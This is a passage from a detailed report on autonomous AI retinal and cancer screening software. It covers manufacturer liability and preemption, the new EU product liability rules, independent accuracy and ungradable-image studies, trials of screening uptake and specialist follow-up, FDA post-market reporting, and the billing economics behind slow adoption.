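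*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a pacemaker wire with 510(k) clearance. The Court let the patient's claims go ahead because the FDA had only compared the wire with an earlier product and had not required any particular design. It noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing an application for premarket approval, compared with 20 for a 510(k).

FDA clearance, in the narrow sense of the word, generally does not give a device the protection of preemption, though Stanford HAI describes preemption as covering certain devices that the FDA has "cleared". Even premarket approval still allows claims that the company broke the FDA's own requirements, for example by selling a version that differed from the approved one.

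As a result, the more thoroughly the FDA has reviewed autonomous software, the fewer claims an injured patient may have against its maker. AutoPap, which signed off on cervical slides without a technician, had premarket approval. A woman whose cancer it missed would probably find most claims against the manufacturer blocked, while a patient whom IDx-DR had wrongly cleared could probably sue its manufacturer. Injured patients could still sue the laboratory or clinic, so preemption can shift liability for an error to people with less control over the software. Hanhart and colleagues call professionals "liability sinks" when they are held accountable for AI decisions over which they have limited control.

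The Supreme Court has not decided how preemption applies to De Novo devices. A manufacturer could argue that claims against it are preempted because the FDA judged IDx-DR's own safety and effectiveness, as it does in premarket approval, and attached special controls to this specific type of device. Rules for a device type can be enough to preempt a claim. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the FDA's detailed rules for toxic shock syndrome warnings on tampons blocked a claim that the warning was inadequate.

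The special controls for retinal software are much less specific. They require the manufacturer to measure sensitivity but set no minimum, and they leave the algorithm's design to the manufacturer. A jury could therefore find that the software missed too much disease without contradicting any federal figure. Federal law seems unlikely to preempt that claim, though courts could decide either way on whether it preempts a claim about the wording of a required warning. The question affects the whole category because the same controls apply to the later products with 510(k) clearance.

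### The new European rules

In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, whether the software runs on a device in the clinic or on a remote server. The 1985 directive it replaces did not make clear whether software was a product.

The patient doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Several provisions make this easier when the product is hard to understand:

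- If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as she shows that they are likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.
- The company remains liable for defects that come from its updates, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety, while the software is under its control.

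The last provision could matter for a system like Vara's, which sets an operating point for each screening site and keeps monitoring it after the sale. If a later software change caused the system to close far more mammograms with cancer as normal, Vara could not escape liability by showing that the original version was sound.

A missed cancer still does not automatically make the software defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The PRAIM results imply that Vara's software will classify a small share of cancers as normal. A woman whose cancer was one of these might lose her claim if the screening programme had accepted that level of risk and the software had worked as described. Courts have yet to decide how much safety a patient may expect from software that replaces a radiologist.

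Manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude this liability to patients. European law therefore requires part of what Digital Diagnostics promises in the United States. Separate EU medical device rules require manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size. If a manufacturer becomes insolvent, the new directive allows countries to compensate patients through a special scheme but doesn't require them to have one.

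Products on the market before the new directive applies stay under the old rules, although a substantial modification can bring software under the new ones. If the same brand of software missed cancers in two women, they could therefore have different rights, depending on which version their screening sites used.

### The October 2026 submissions

American doctors and hospitals again argued that developers should be accountable in October 2026, when comments were due on an FDA discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice (RAPS, *GenAI*). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to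 evaluate them. The American Hospital Association filed its recommendations on 19 October (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026).

The current retinal systems are not generative AI, but the AMA has made the same argument about them since 2019. The FDA can give the providers only part of what they want. It can require companies to test their products, report problems and monitor performance, but courts, state legislatures or Congress would have to decide who pays an injured patient. MGMA, an association for medical group practices, has asked Congress to protect practices from liability connected with AI that others developed.

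The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and health systems, warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly designed framework could delay products and discourage investment. It wants the requirements to rise gradually with risk, and it wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before it affects care. If having a reviewer reduces the evidence a manufacturer must supply, manufacturers have a reason to add one, and an injured patient then has a clinician to sue, although the Chamber is not demanding that doctors accept liability.

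In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, advised that doctors remain responsible for the AI they use and accountable for harm that results. Medical boards discipline doctors but don't award damages, so this advice doesn't settle who pays. It is also easier to apply to a doctor who acts on an AI's suggestion than to one who receives a finished result from an AI retinal exam.

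### Does accepted liability make autonomy acceptable?

Abràmoff's definition counts software as autonomous only if its maker accepts liability. Regulators and billing experts have not adopted that condition. None of the FDA's six special controls requires insurance or a promise to pay, and the only test in the AMA's billing taxonomy is whether the software interprets the data without a professional. If Hanhart and colleagues are right that IDx-DR's liability arrangement is unique, competing systems have FDA clearance and work without a reviewing clinician even though their makers have not made the same promise. Cervical laboratories and the Scottish screening programme were using software to close cases before Abràmoff proposed the definition.

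The promise may still persuade doctors to use the software. The AMA lists possible liability among physicians' most significant concerns about AI. The MedTech Dive article argues that if doctors had to take responsibility for each result, they would need to review it, which would limit how much work the software could take over and which doctors could use it. A family doctor who has no way to check a retinal finding has good reason to ask who will pay if it is wrong.

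Liability should also give the maker a reason to keep its product accurate after the sale, when the special controls do not require it to measure accuracy. That incentive is probably weak for retinal screening. The maker pays only when patients discover an error, connect it to the test and can prove it harmed them, and most of the people the test wrongly clears will never bring a claim.

*Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues) discusses liability alongside regulation and payment. Abràmoff, the main advocate of makers accepting liability, is a co-author (Digital Diagnostics, 2023), so even he doesn't present it as enough. A clinic also has to be able to pay for the test. The evidence suggests that regulation is the more basic condition, because clinics can buy an authorized system from a maker that disclaims liability, but a maker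 can't legally market an unauthorized one in the United States by promising to pay for its mistakes.

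## Does the accuracy hold up in ordinary clinics, and do patients benefit?

The manufacturers' trials measured how often the software was right in clinics the companies had chosen. They left open whether it is as accurate in routine use, how often it can't read the photographs, whether the people it flags see a specialist, and whether patients keep more of their sight. Independent researchers have studied the first two questions. Most of the evidence on follow-up comes from trials in which the maker of IDx-DR took part, and no trial of an autonomous retinal system appears to have measured patients' vision.

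### Accuracy outside the manufacturers' trials

In 2021, American researchers tested seven systems on photographs of nearly 24,000 veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86%, but they did not say which company's system got which result, so a clinic could not use the study to choose a product.

A larger comparison, published in 2025, names the products. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight systems on about 1.2 million photographs from a public screening programme in north-east London. The health service and two charities funded the study, and the companies had no access to the human grades. The researchers invited 25 companies. Eyenuk entered EyeArt, but Digital Diagnostics and iHealthScreen did not take part, so the study has no results for IDx-DR or iPredict-DR.

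EyeArt flagged 98.2% of the cases that would be referred to a hospital eye clinic under English rules. It also flagged 39.8% of the cases without disease serious enough for referral, so its specificity was about 60%, compared with 88% in the trial that supported its first FDA clearance.

Much of that gap comes from what counted as a false alarm. The researchers were testing the software for triage, so they counted any sign of retinopathy, or any photograph the software could not assess, as a positive result. About half of EyeArt's false alarms were people with mild retinopathy. The English "mild" grade includes level 35 on the ETDRS scale, which the FDA-cleared systems are supposed to flag. But EyeArt also flagged 26% of the people in whom graders saw no retinopathy. The version tested was newer than the one the FDA has cleared, and experienced screening staff took the photographs after dilating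 the patients' pupils, so a family doctor's office might get different results.

False alarms were also more common among Black and older patients. Among people without disease needing referral, EyeArt flagged 48% of Black patients and 36% of white patients. It flagged 56% of those aged 75 or older and 33% of those aged 45 to 59. If a clinic used the same settings without human graders, Black and older patients would be more likely to make needless trips to a specialist. Sensitivity hardly varied by ethnic group.

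Eyenuk's own earlier figures looked more balanced. Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, analysed stored photographs from 101,710 visits to 404 primary care clinics and found a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 91.1%. They tested an older version of EyeArt, and Eyenuk staff helped write the paper.

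The most recent independent study of IDx-DR comes from a German hospital for people with diabetes. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) compared the software's results with an ophthalmologist's examination of the same patients through dilated pupils. The European version of IDx-DR reports four grades, from no retinopathy to severe. Among patients who received a result, the software's grade matched the ophthalmologist's for 54.2%, was more severe for 41.0%, and was milder for 4.8%.

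IDx-DR seems to have graded some patients too high, because ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs also gave a lower grade than the software 43.6% of the time. Some of the software's higher grades may still have been right, since ophthalmologists often miss early retinopathy. Many of these disagreements would not matter in the United States, where "none" and "mild" both produce a negative result. The software was much better at detecting severe disease, with a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 90.5%. Of the 26 people it graded too low, only two had severe retinopathy.

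In a Dutch study, IDx-DR's measured sensitivity depended heavily on the scale specialists used for grading. For the same patients and photographs, its sensitivity for disease needing referral was 91% by one European scale but 68% by the international scale, according to the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. Specificity barely changed.

There seems to be no independent study of AEYE-DS in routine use, so its accuracy figures still come from the company's trials. Reviews can make the field evidence seem more extensive than it is. For example, the main table of *Real-World Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, from May 2026, includes several studies that tested software on stored datasets. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes an independent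 test of four named products on photographs from Tanzania, but none is among the FDA-cleared systems.

### Photographs the software can't read

IDx-DR gave a result for 96.1% of patients in its main trial, but for 555 of 875 (63.4%) in the German hospital. The staff there could not get a full set of photographs for 92 people, and the software rejected the photographs of another 228.

Hunfeld and colleagues made the test harder than the normal procedure. They gave no patients pupil-widening drops and did not let staff retake photographs the software rejected. In the American trial, staff could make six attempts, and about a quarter of the patients had drops. The German patients were also in hospital, and the study did not exclude people with known eye disease. The 63.4% is therefore a poor estimate for an American clinic that follows the instructions, though a clinic that skips the drops or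 is too busy to retake photographs may see similar results.

Hunfeld and colleagues avoided pupil-dilating drops because the drops can cause acute glaucoma and a screening clinic may have no eye doctor on hand. But they also cite a Dutch study in which two of 6,760 people developed acute glaucoma, a risk of 0.03%. When more than a third of patients get no result without drops, that risk seems worth taking for most people, provided the clinic knows where to send someone who develops a painful red eye.

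People who got no result were older, averaging over 60, compared with 46 for those who got one. IDx-DR produced a result for only 32% of people with pupils smaller than 3 mm. Disease also made failure more likely, and staff could not get a complete set of photographs for 37% of people with severe retinopathy in the left eye. A clinic that treated "no result" as a reason to wait would neglect some of the patients who most needed a specialist.

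Of the 875 patients, 472 either had no result or had disease that IDx-DR graded as moderate or severe. If all 472 had gone to an eye doctor, the software would have spared fewer than half of the 875 patients a visit.

A medical student got better at taking usable photographs with practice. The software rejected 47% of the student's photograph sets on the first day with the camera, none by the fourth day, and 19% after a break of more than six months. A small clinic that tests a few patients a month may never build up the skill, or may lose it whenever the trained assistant leaves.

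Failure rates varied widely in other studies. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review of systems in clinical use, reports that between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable. In one study, the software rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected only 16%, so part of the problem was a strict quality check. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* reports that 99.8% of 1,996 photographs taken without drops were good enough for EyeArt. They were taken with the same model of Topcon camera that the German hospital mainly used, so the camera alone can't explain the German failures.

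The percentage of unreadable images can also understate how many patients get no result. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, a pilot study in Oslo, notes that EyeArt could not analyse one eye alone, so patients with one unreadable eye got no result. If 5% of eyes were unreadable and failures in the two eyes were independent, nearly 10% of patients would get no result.

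A quality check can also be too lenient. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) tested RetinaLyze, a European system without FDA clearance, in ten Danish practices. The software rejected none of the photographs, although two human checkers judged 18.6% of them ungradable. RetinaLyze found 14 of 19 eyes with retinopathy, and two of the five it missed had ungradable photographs. The practices would not have known, because the software returned an ordinary negative result.

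The Danish patients also had a full eye examination, which found problems other than retinopathy in 96 of the 183. These included cataract, possible glaucoma and poor vision, and many were mild.

### Getting more people screened

An accurate test doesn't help patients who never take it. Abràmoff's team cite insurance data in which only 15.3% of Americans with diabetes had regular eye exams. The FDA estimates that about half see an eye doctor each year. The insurance figure may be much lower because it includes only people who kept going back.

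The best evidence that autonomous software closes this gap is a randomized trial called ACCESS. The trial, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024), enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 at two sites of a children's diabetes centre in Baltimore. Half were assigned to have an IDx-DR exam during their visit. The others got a referral to an eye care provider, a handout and a scripted explanation of why the exam mattered. Michael Abràmoff, the founder of Digital Diagnostics, was an author.

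| Within six months | IDx-DR at the visit | Referral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People analysed | 81 | 82 |
| Completed an eye exam | 81 (100%) | 18 (22%) |
| Had a positive finding | 25 | 0 |
| Saw an eye care provider | 16 of the 25 with a positive result | 18 |

The 100% completion rate is less surprising given that these families had already come to the clinic and agreed to take part, and the test took only ten minutes. The 22% is more informative, because most families did not make a separate trip even after a careful explanation. Offering the test at an existing appointment removes the need for that trip.

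The trial used IDx-DR in patients under 22, the minimum authorized age, so a retina specialist also read all the photographs and found no disease that the software had missed. The specificity was 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 positive results were false alarms. That is a heavy burden for children and parents, but young people's reflective retinas are known to be difficult for this software, and results should be better in adults.

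In ACCESS, 63% of the 35 participants who had never had a diabetic eye exam were Black and 83% had Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, compared with 28% and 37% of those who had been examined before. When Wolf and colleagues adjusted for several factors, only the time since diabetes diagnosis was still associated with whether participants had ever been examined. Because only 35 people had never been examined, the analysis could easily have missed a separate effect of race or income.

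Everyone in the IDx-DR group was tested, so testing rates could not differ by race or income. But Abràmoff and colleagues acknowledge that clinics serving minority, rural and low-income communities have been slower to adopt the desktop system because of its cost and the space and staff time it takes. If mainly well-funded clinics buy the software, it could help their poorer patients while widening the gap between communities.

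### From a positive result to a specialist

In ACCESS, similar numbers of people saw an eye care provider in the software group (16) and the referral group (18). The software's advantage was in identifying whom to send. Wolf and colleagues conclude that it improved follow-through, because 16 of the 25 people with a positive result (64%) saw a provider within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. But those 25 people had just been told they might have eye disease, while the referral group had been told only to get checked.

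Follow-up may be lower than 64% in an ordinary clinic, since a study coordinator gave the families a scripted explanation of what to do next. Wolf and colleagues cite follow-up rates of 5 to 30% after remote screening, where patients get their results days later. They also cite a trial of assistive software in which immediate results raised follow-up by 30% compared with results after three to five days. The benefit seems to come from the speed of the result. Autonomous software makes a fast result easy, but a human reader who responds while the patient waits might do as well.

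In a clinic with 1,000 patients and a prevalence of 12%, IDx-DR would find about 105 of the 120 people with the disease and miss 15. If 64% of the 105 then saw a specialist, 67 would be seen and 38 would drop out despite a correct result. At a follow-up rate of 30%, 73 would drop out. A clinic that already has the software could therefore do more good by getting patients to their appointments than by buying a slightly more accurate product.

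*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues, 2023) describes how four American health centres tried to get referred patients to see a specialist. Staff booked the specialist appointment before the patient left, and at least one centre employed a coordinator to follow up on referrals. Its authors all worked for Digital Diagnostics, and the paper gives no figures for how many patients kept their appointments.

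A trial planned in Tanzania will use a better measure. Its protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, defines the main result as the share of all people whose disease needs referral who reach the eye clinic within eight weeks. Failures therefore include both patients the software misses and those who get a correct result but don't go to the clinic. In the example above, the share would be 67 of 120, or 56%.

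### Saving the specialist's time

Where specialists are scarce, autonomous software might help by keeping healthy people out of the queue. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abràmoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested this at an eye hospital in Bangladesh with three specialists. Digital Diagnostics was again involved, through Abràmoff and other staff.

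The researchers randomly assigned each of 105 clinic days to one of two procedures. Every eligible patient with diabetes had an IDx-DR exam. On 51 days, patients with a negative result could go home without seeing a specialist. On the other 54, everyone saw a specialist regardless of the result.

On the days it used the software, the clinic completed 1.59 visits per specialist hour for people with diabetes, compared with 1.14 on other days, an increase of about 40%. The specialists themselves saw 1.12 people with diabetes an hour with or without the software (858 in 763 hours on software days and 920 in 819 hours on the others). The whole increase came from the 331 patients whose visit ended with the software's result.

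That is still a saving if those 331 patients did not need a specialist. The patients who did see one had more complicated problems, which is the purpose of sorting them. In the trial, the clinic dealt with more people when it used the software, but it did not schedule more treatments for diabetic eye disease. It scheduled 0.61 a day with the software and 0.70 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

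The risk also differed from that in an American doctor's office, because the Bangladeshi patients had already come to see a specialist and the software's result replaced the specialist's examination. Compared with human graders, the software had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 84.0%. These figures imply that roughly six of the 331 people who went home had disease that needed attention.

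### Does anyone keep more sight?

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of benefit among all AI devices the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 to registered trials, and only three to a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life.

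The main text does not identify the three devices, and the researchers did not sort the 1,357 by how independently they work, so we can't tell from the count whether any of the three is autonomous. None of the retinal trials described so far would qualify, because they measured accuracy, completed exams or visits per hour. Abulibdeh and colleagues classify results of this kind as surrogate or process measures.

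Three is probably an undercount, because the researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries and acknowledge that they may have missed others. But an earlier review, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, also found few randomized trials. Of the 691 devices it covers, only six had randomized trials reported in their FDA summaries.

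The main trial of IDx-DR showed only that the software can recognise a condition that threatens sight, because nobody followed the patients over time. Its makers say the trial tested the software against "patient outcome", because the experts used a grading scale that predicts who will lose vision (Wolf and colleagues). Earlier researchers did establish that the scale predicts this, by following patients for years. Abràmoff's team estimate from such data that about 11% of people at level 35 or above would have at least moderate vision loss within a year without treatment.

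The case for a benefit is still fairly strong, because treatment works. Hunfeld and colleagues cite an estimate that screening and early treatment reduce the risk of blindness from retinopathy by about 56%. Others have claimed 95% for systematic screening, but both figures assume that patients get the treatment. The evidence on whether positive results lead to treatment is weak. It consists of data on 16 young people in Baltimore and a finding that the number of treatments in Bangladesh did not change.

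A trial that measured vision would have to be large. Of 1,000 people with diabetes, 120 might have the disease, and about 13 of those (11%) would lose vision within a year without treatment. If a screening programme with the software halved that number, a trial would need about 3,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. ACCESS had 164 altogether. A company that already has clearance has little reason to pay for such a trial.

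### What the FDA learns after launch

After a device goes on sale, the FDA depends heavily on reports from its manufacturer. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to notify the agency after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, such as permanent loss of sight. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. Hospitals and many outpatient facilities have reporting duties too, but the federal rules exempt physicians' offices, where many people would have an autonomous eye exam.

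The FDA can also order surveillance studies of a class II device if its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The special controls for retinal software do not include such a study.

The reports go into a database called MAUDE. Anyone can search most of them online, although Abulibdeh and colleagues list MAUDE among the FDA's non-public ways of monitoring devices. MAUDE is good at revealing dramatic or repeated failures. If a software update produced blank reports or matched results to the wrong patients, staff would notice and complain, and several similar complaints would stand out.

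MAUDE is much less useful for missed diagnoses. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it doesn't record how many people took the test and many incidents go unreported. A single missed case may not look like a malfunction, because doctors can already read on IDx-DR's label that the test misses some disease. Few reports could mean that the product is safe or that nobody has found the errors.

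Some problems have led to recalls, though mostly of other kinds of AI. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 devices, which found that 6% had been recalled, nearly half of them within a year of clearance.

### Errors that nobody reviews

The FDA will learn of a missed case only if the patient returns or develops symptoms, someone finds the disease, and that person suspects it was already there at the last test. Retinopathy progresses, so a positive result this year doesn't prove that last year's negative was wrong. To check, somebody would have to retrieve the old photographs and have an expert read them, and a family doctor has no routine reason to ask for that.

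The next annual test may not catch the mistake either. The FDA counted on repeat screening when it authorized IDx-DR, but if a patient's disease has hardly changed, the same locked algorithm may well miss it again. The algorithm should be more likely to detect retinopathy as it worsens, though macular swelling may stay hard to see in the photographs.

Researchers found the errors in Germany and Denmark only because every patient they counted also had an ophthalmologist's examination. Clinics could have experts check a sample of negative results. In the example of 1,000 patients, about one negative result in 54 would be wrong. That makes checking far more practical than it is for mammograms, where radiologists would have to reread thousands of closed cases to find one cancer. Experts who checked 1,000 negative results should find about 18 errors. If the software's sensitivity had fallen from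 87% to 77%, they should find about 33, an increase that would be hard to explain by chance.

In the LumineticsGo trial, the software missed vision-threatening disease in 14 eyes, and the expert graders reading the photographs missed it in all 14 too, so an audit that only reread the photographs would not have caught them. To find such errors, a clinic would have to invite some patients with negative results back for a full eye examination, including a scan of the macula.

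## How widely are these systems used, and what holds buyers back?

American clinics have been able to buy an autonomous eye exam since 2018 and bill for it under its own code, 92229, since January 2021, but few do. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes the best independent count. Shah and colleagues searched the records of 62 health care organizations and found the code for 3,440 patients, which they report as 0.09% of those with diabetes. The rate barely changed, from 58 uses per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023.

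Over the same two years, remote imaging read by a person grew by 185%. Shah and colleagues also report a 90% rise in all remote imaging, human-read and automated combined. These figures can both be right only if the two kinds were about equally common in 2021. By 2023, clinics were therefore sending photographs to human readers more than two and a half times as often as to software.

Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for AEYE Health, put the first two autonomous systems' share of all US screenings below 0.1%. Shah's figure is similar, but it is a share of patients with diabetes, most of whom had no retinal imaging on record. Among those with imaging since 2021, 2.2% had the autonomous exam. Neither of Shah's figures is a share of eye exams, because an eye doctor can examine a retina without billing for a photograph.

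More than 80% of patients who had the autonomous exam lived in the South, compared with 40% of those who had other imaging, and almost half were Black, compared with about a quarter. A few organizations probably account for much of the use, so the national rate could be quite different. Billing records also omit exams that clinics give for free.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Medicare is the public insurance for people aged 65 or over and some younger people with disabilities. According to Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, retinal screening ranked below the second most used AI service in Medicare between 2018 and 2023, which reached almost 40,000 people. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, examined claims for 16 million privately insured adults over the same six years. It found 14,133 uses of AI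 software, of which 10,575 were for one heart test, so at most 3,558 were retinal exams.

The newest figures combine the eye exam with other AI services. Pajerowski (2026), in *AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 21 groups of AI services in a national sample of claims and found that the number of patients per month rose from 6,300 in January 2024 to almost 17,000 in December 2025. Insurers allowed $6.3 million for these services in the peak month, or several hundred dollars per patient. They pay less than $50 for a retinal exam, so most of that money went to other kinds of AI.

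Hanhart and colleagues cite the maker's claim that more than 1,000 clinics have LumineticsCore. If Shah's 2023 rate held for all of the roughly 40 million Americans with diabetes, clinics would have done about 23,000 autonomous exams that year across all systems, or about 23 for each of those 1,000 clinics. The average may be higher, because the clinic count is more recent than the exam count. Still, the estimate suggests that many clinics have the system but seldom use it.

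### Getting paid

One payment under code 92229 covers both eyes. It pays for staff, equipment and software, with nothing for a doctor's interpretation.

Medicare's formula for such costs did not easily accommodate a fee charged for each use of software. Medicare rejected the value that the American Medical Association's advisory committee proposed and at first let its regional contractors set the rates, which were lower, according to Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening*. It later set a national rate based on a service it considered comparable. That rate was $45.75 in 2023, according to Manatt.

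Private insurers negotiate their own rates, and Pajerowski found that they often pay very different amounts for the same AI service. Pajerowski also found that code 92229 was arguably the most widely contracted of the AI codes, by number of both insurance networks and provider groups.

The second source of money is a quality score. The National Committee for Quality Assurance, which sets the measures Americans use to compare health plans, scores each plan on the share of its members with diabetes who have a documented eye exam. It reworded this measure so that an autonomous exam counts, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, which Michael Abràmoff co-wrote. Medicare uses the same measure in its Star Ratings and pays bonuses to private Medicare plans with high ratings. The bonus goes to the plan, so a clinic gains only if its contract gives it a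 share.

Buyers seem to watch this measure. Optomed, a Finnish company, makes the handheld Aurora camera that clinics use with AEYE-DS. Early in 2026, it was unclear whether Medicare would keep the eye exam in the ratings, and Optomed's *Interim Report January–March 2026* (2026) says the uncertainty affected the timing of orders. Medicare confirmed in April that the exam would stay. A health plan that wants the exam on record has no particular reason to care whether software or a person reads the photographs.

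### One clinic's sums

Suppose a clinic pays $15,000 for a camera that lasts five years, plus $1,000 a year for upkeep and training. That comes to $4,000 a year, however many patients it tests. Each test costs another $25 for software and $8 in staff time. These costs are assumptions, and a clinic would have to substitute its own quotes. The payment is Medicare's 2023 rate.

Each test then leaves $45.75 − $25 − $8 = $12.75 towards the fixed costs, and the clinic breaks even at $4,000 ÷ $12.75, or 314 tests a year.

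| Tests a year | Payments | Software and staff | Camera, upkeep and training | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | $9,150 | $6,600 | $4,000 | −$1,450 |
| 314 | $14,366 | $10,362 | $4,000 | about $0 |
| 500 | $22,875 | $16,500 | $4,000 | $2,375 |
| 1,000 | $45,750 | $33,000 | $4,000 | $8,750 |

The margin is so thin that small changes in cost or payment greatly change the number of tests the clinic needs. At a payment of $40, it needs 572. It would need 843 if retakes and dilating drops doubled the average staff time, and 1,455 if the software cost $35 a test. If a health plan added $10 for each completed exam, the clinic would need only 176.

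A doctor with 2,000 patients might have about 200 with diabetes. If half of them already see an eye doctor, 100 are left, so keeping one camera busy takes at least three doctors with that many patients, even if every patient agrees to the test. The four health centres that Goldstein and colleagues followed did 89 exams a month in total at the start and 174 a month one year later. If each centre had one camera, that would be a rate of 267 exams a year per camera at the start, which loses money in this example, and 522 by the end, which makes a small profit.

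KFF Health News reported in 2024 that one group of clinics had done about 700 exams in a year, and nearly a quarter were positive. The group would earn about $4,900 from that volume if it used one camera, but would lose about $3,100 if it had bought three cameras for three sites.

In *How CPT 92229 turns DR screening into a revenue line*, AEYE Health advertises the test to family doctors as a new source of income. That may be true for a large practice, but a small one comes closer to breaking even. A health system with its own eye department is better placed, because it also earns from the patients the software refers. In Shah's study, 7.74% of autonomous exams led to a cross-sectional scan of the retina, compared with 5.53% of the exams that people read remotely.

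*Five-year cost-effectiveness of AI for adult diabetic eye exams* (Ahmed, Abramoff and Lehmann, 2026) models a small primary care network and a large integrated system over five years, from the health system's point of view. It allows for the large system being willing to pay about twice as much per patient. Such a model includes the value of finding disease, which does not appear in a family doctor's accounts.

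### The obstacles

The FDA clears each product for particular cameras, so a clinic that owns a different camera has to buy a compatible one. Europe has the same problem. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a Spanish hospital that considered six certified products, including IDx-DR and EyeArt. None fully supported its patients, cameras and imaging procedure. Few could exchange data directly with its systems, and those that could gave no detailed score for image quality. The hospital had its own software built instead of buying any of them.

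Hanhart and colleagues cite studies in which 12 to 43% of retinal photographs taken without pupil-dilating drops were unreadable, compared with 3.4% of those taken with them. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say that an IDx-DR exam can take up to 30 minutes, too long for a busy primary care office. Most patients don't need the drops, but a clinic can't know in advance who will, and one half-hour wait can delay the morning's other appointments.

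Workflow can limit use, because someone has to find the patients who are due, fit the test into the visit and book the referral. At two of Goldstein's four centres, use stayed low until a senior clinician took charge of the programme. It then rose from 8 to 95 exams a month at one centre and from 16 to 79 at the other. Those peaks add up to 174, the final monthly total for all four centres. Either the other two centres were doing almost no exams by then, or the two successful ones had already fallen below their peaks. Goldstein and colleagues, who all worked for the maker, present the total as evidence of lasting success.

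Staff must enter orders and results by hand if the software is not connected to the clinic's record system. AEYE Health has expanded its connection to Epic, a widely used record system, so doctors can order the exam and receive the result in Epic, according to Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR*. This removes one obstacle for large hospitals but does less for a small practice that uses a different system.

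Autonomous software competes with human readers who review images remotely. EyePACS, the largest American remote-reading network, has served hundreds of clinics for more than 20 years and has identified over 140,000 patients with sight-threatening disease, according to Retinal Physician's *Optain Health Acquires EyePACS*. A clinic that already sends its photographs to such a network would get a faster answer from autonomous software but would have to change a routine that works.

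### Do specialists stand in the way?

Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, offer an economic reason to expect doctors to resist these systems. In their model, a doctor gains when AI makes work easier but loses income when AI replaces paid reviews. Suppose a review earns a radiologist $50 more than their time is worth, and AI saves $25 of effort on each case. While the radiologist still writes the report, they gain $25 a case from AI. If AI improves enough to write the report alone, they keep at most the $25 saving and lose the $50, which leaves them at least $25 a case worse off than without AI.

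Doctors in the model support AI at first but oppose it once it gets good enough, and their opposition harms patients more as the AI improves. This result depends on how doctors are paid. Doctors in Danish public hospitals are on salaries, so they don't lose a fee when software reads a normal X-ray.

The model is theoretical, and Fooken and colleagues say they don't attribute motives to particular decisions. But the model fits what American radiologists' organizations told the FDA in 2020. They supported assistive AI but opposed software that interprets scans without a physician's confirmation, including software that would only set aside normal scans. Their stated reason was that performance can vary between sites, which is a sound concern whatever effect their position has on their members' income.

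By contrast, the American Academy of Ophthalmology objected to the low rates that Medicare's contractors set for code 92229. Fooken and colleagues suggest that eye doctors have less to lose because, if the software mainly tests people who would otherwise have had no exam, it replaces few paid exams and every positive result is a possible new patient. Specialists' opposition is therefore a poor explanation for the slow sales of retinal systems, though it could matter much more for software that reports X-rays or mammograms.

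### Do buyers fear errors that nobody checks?

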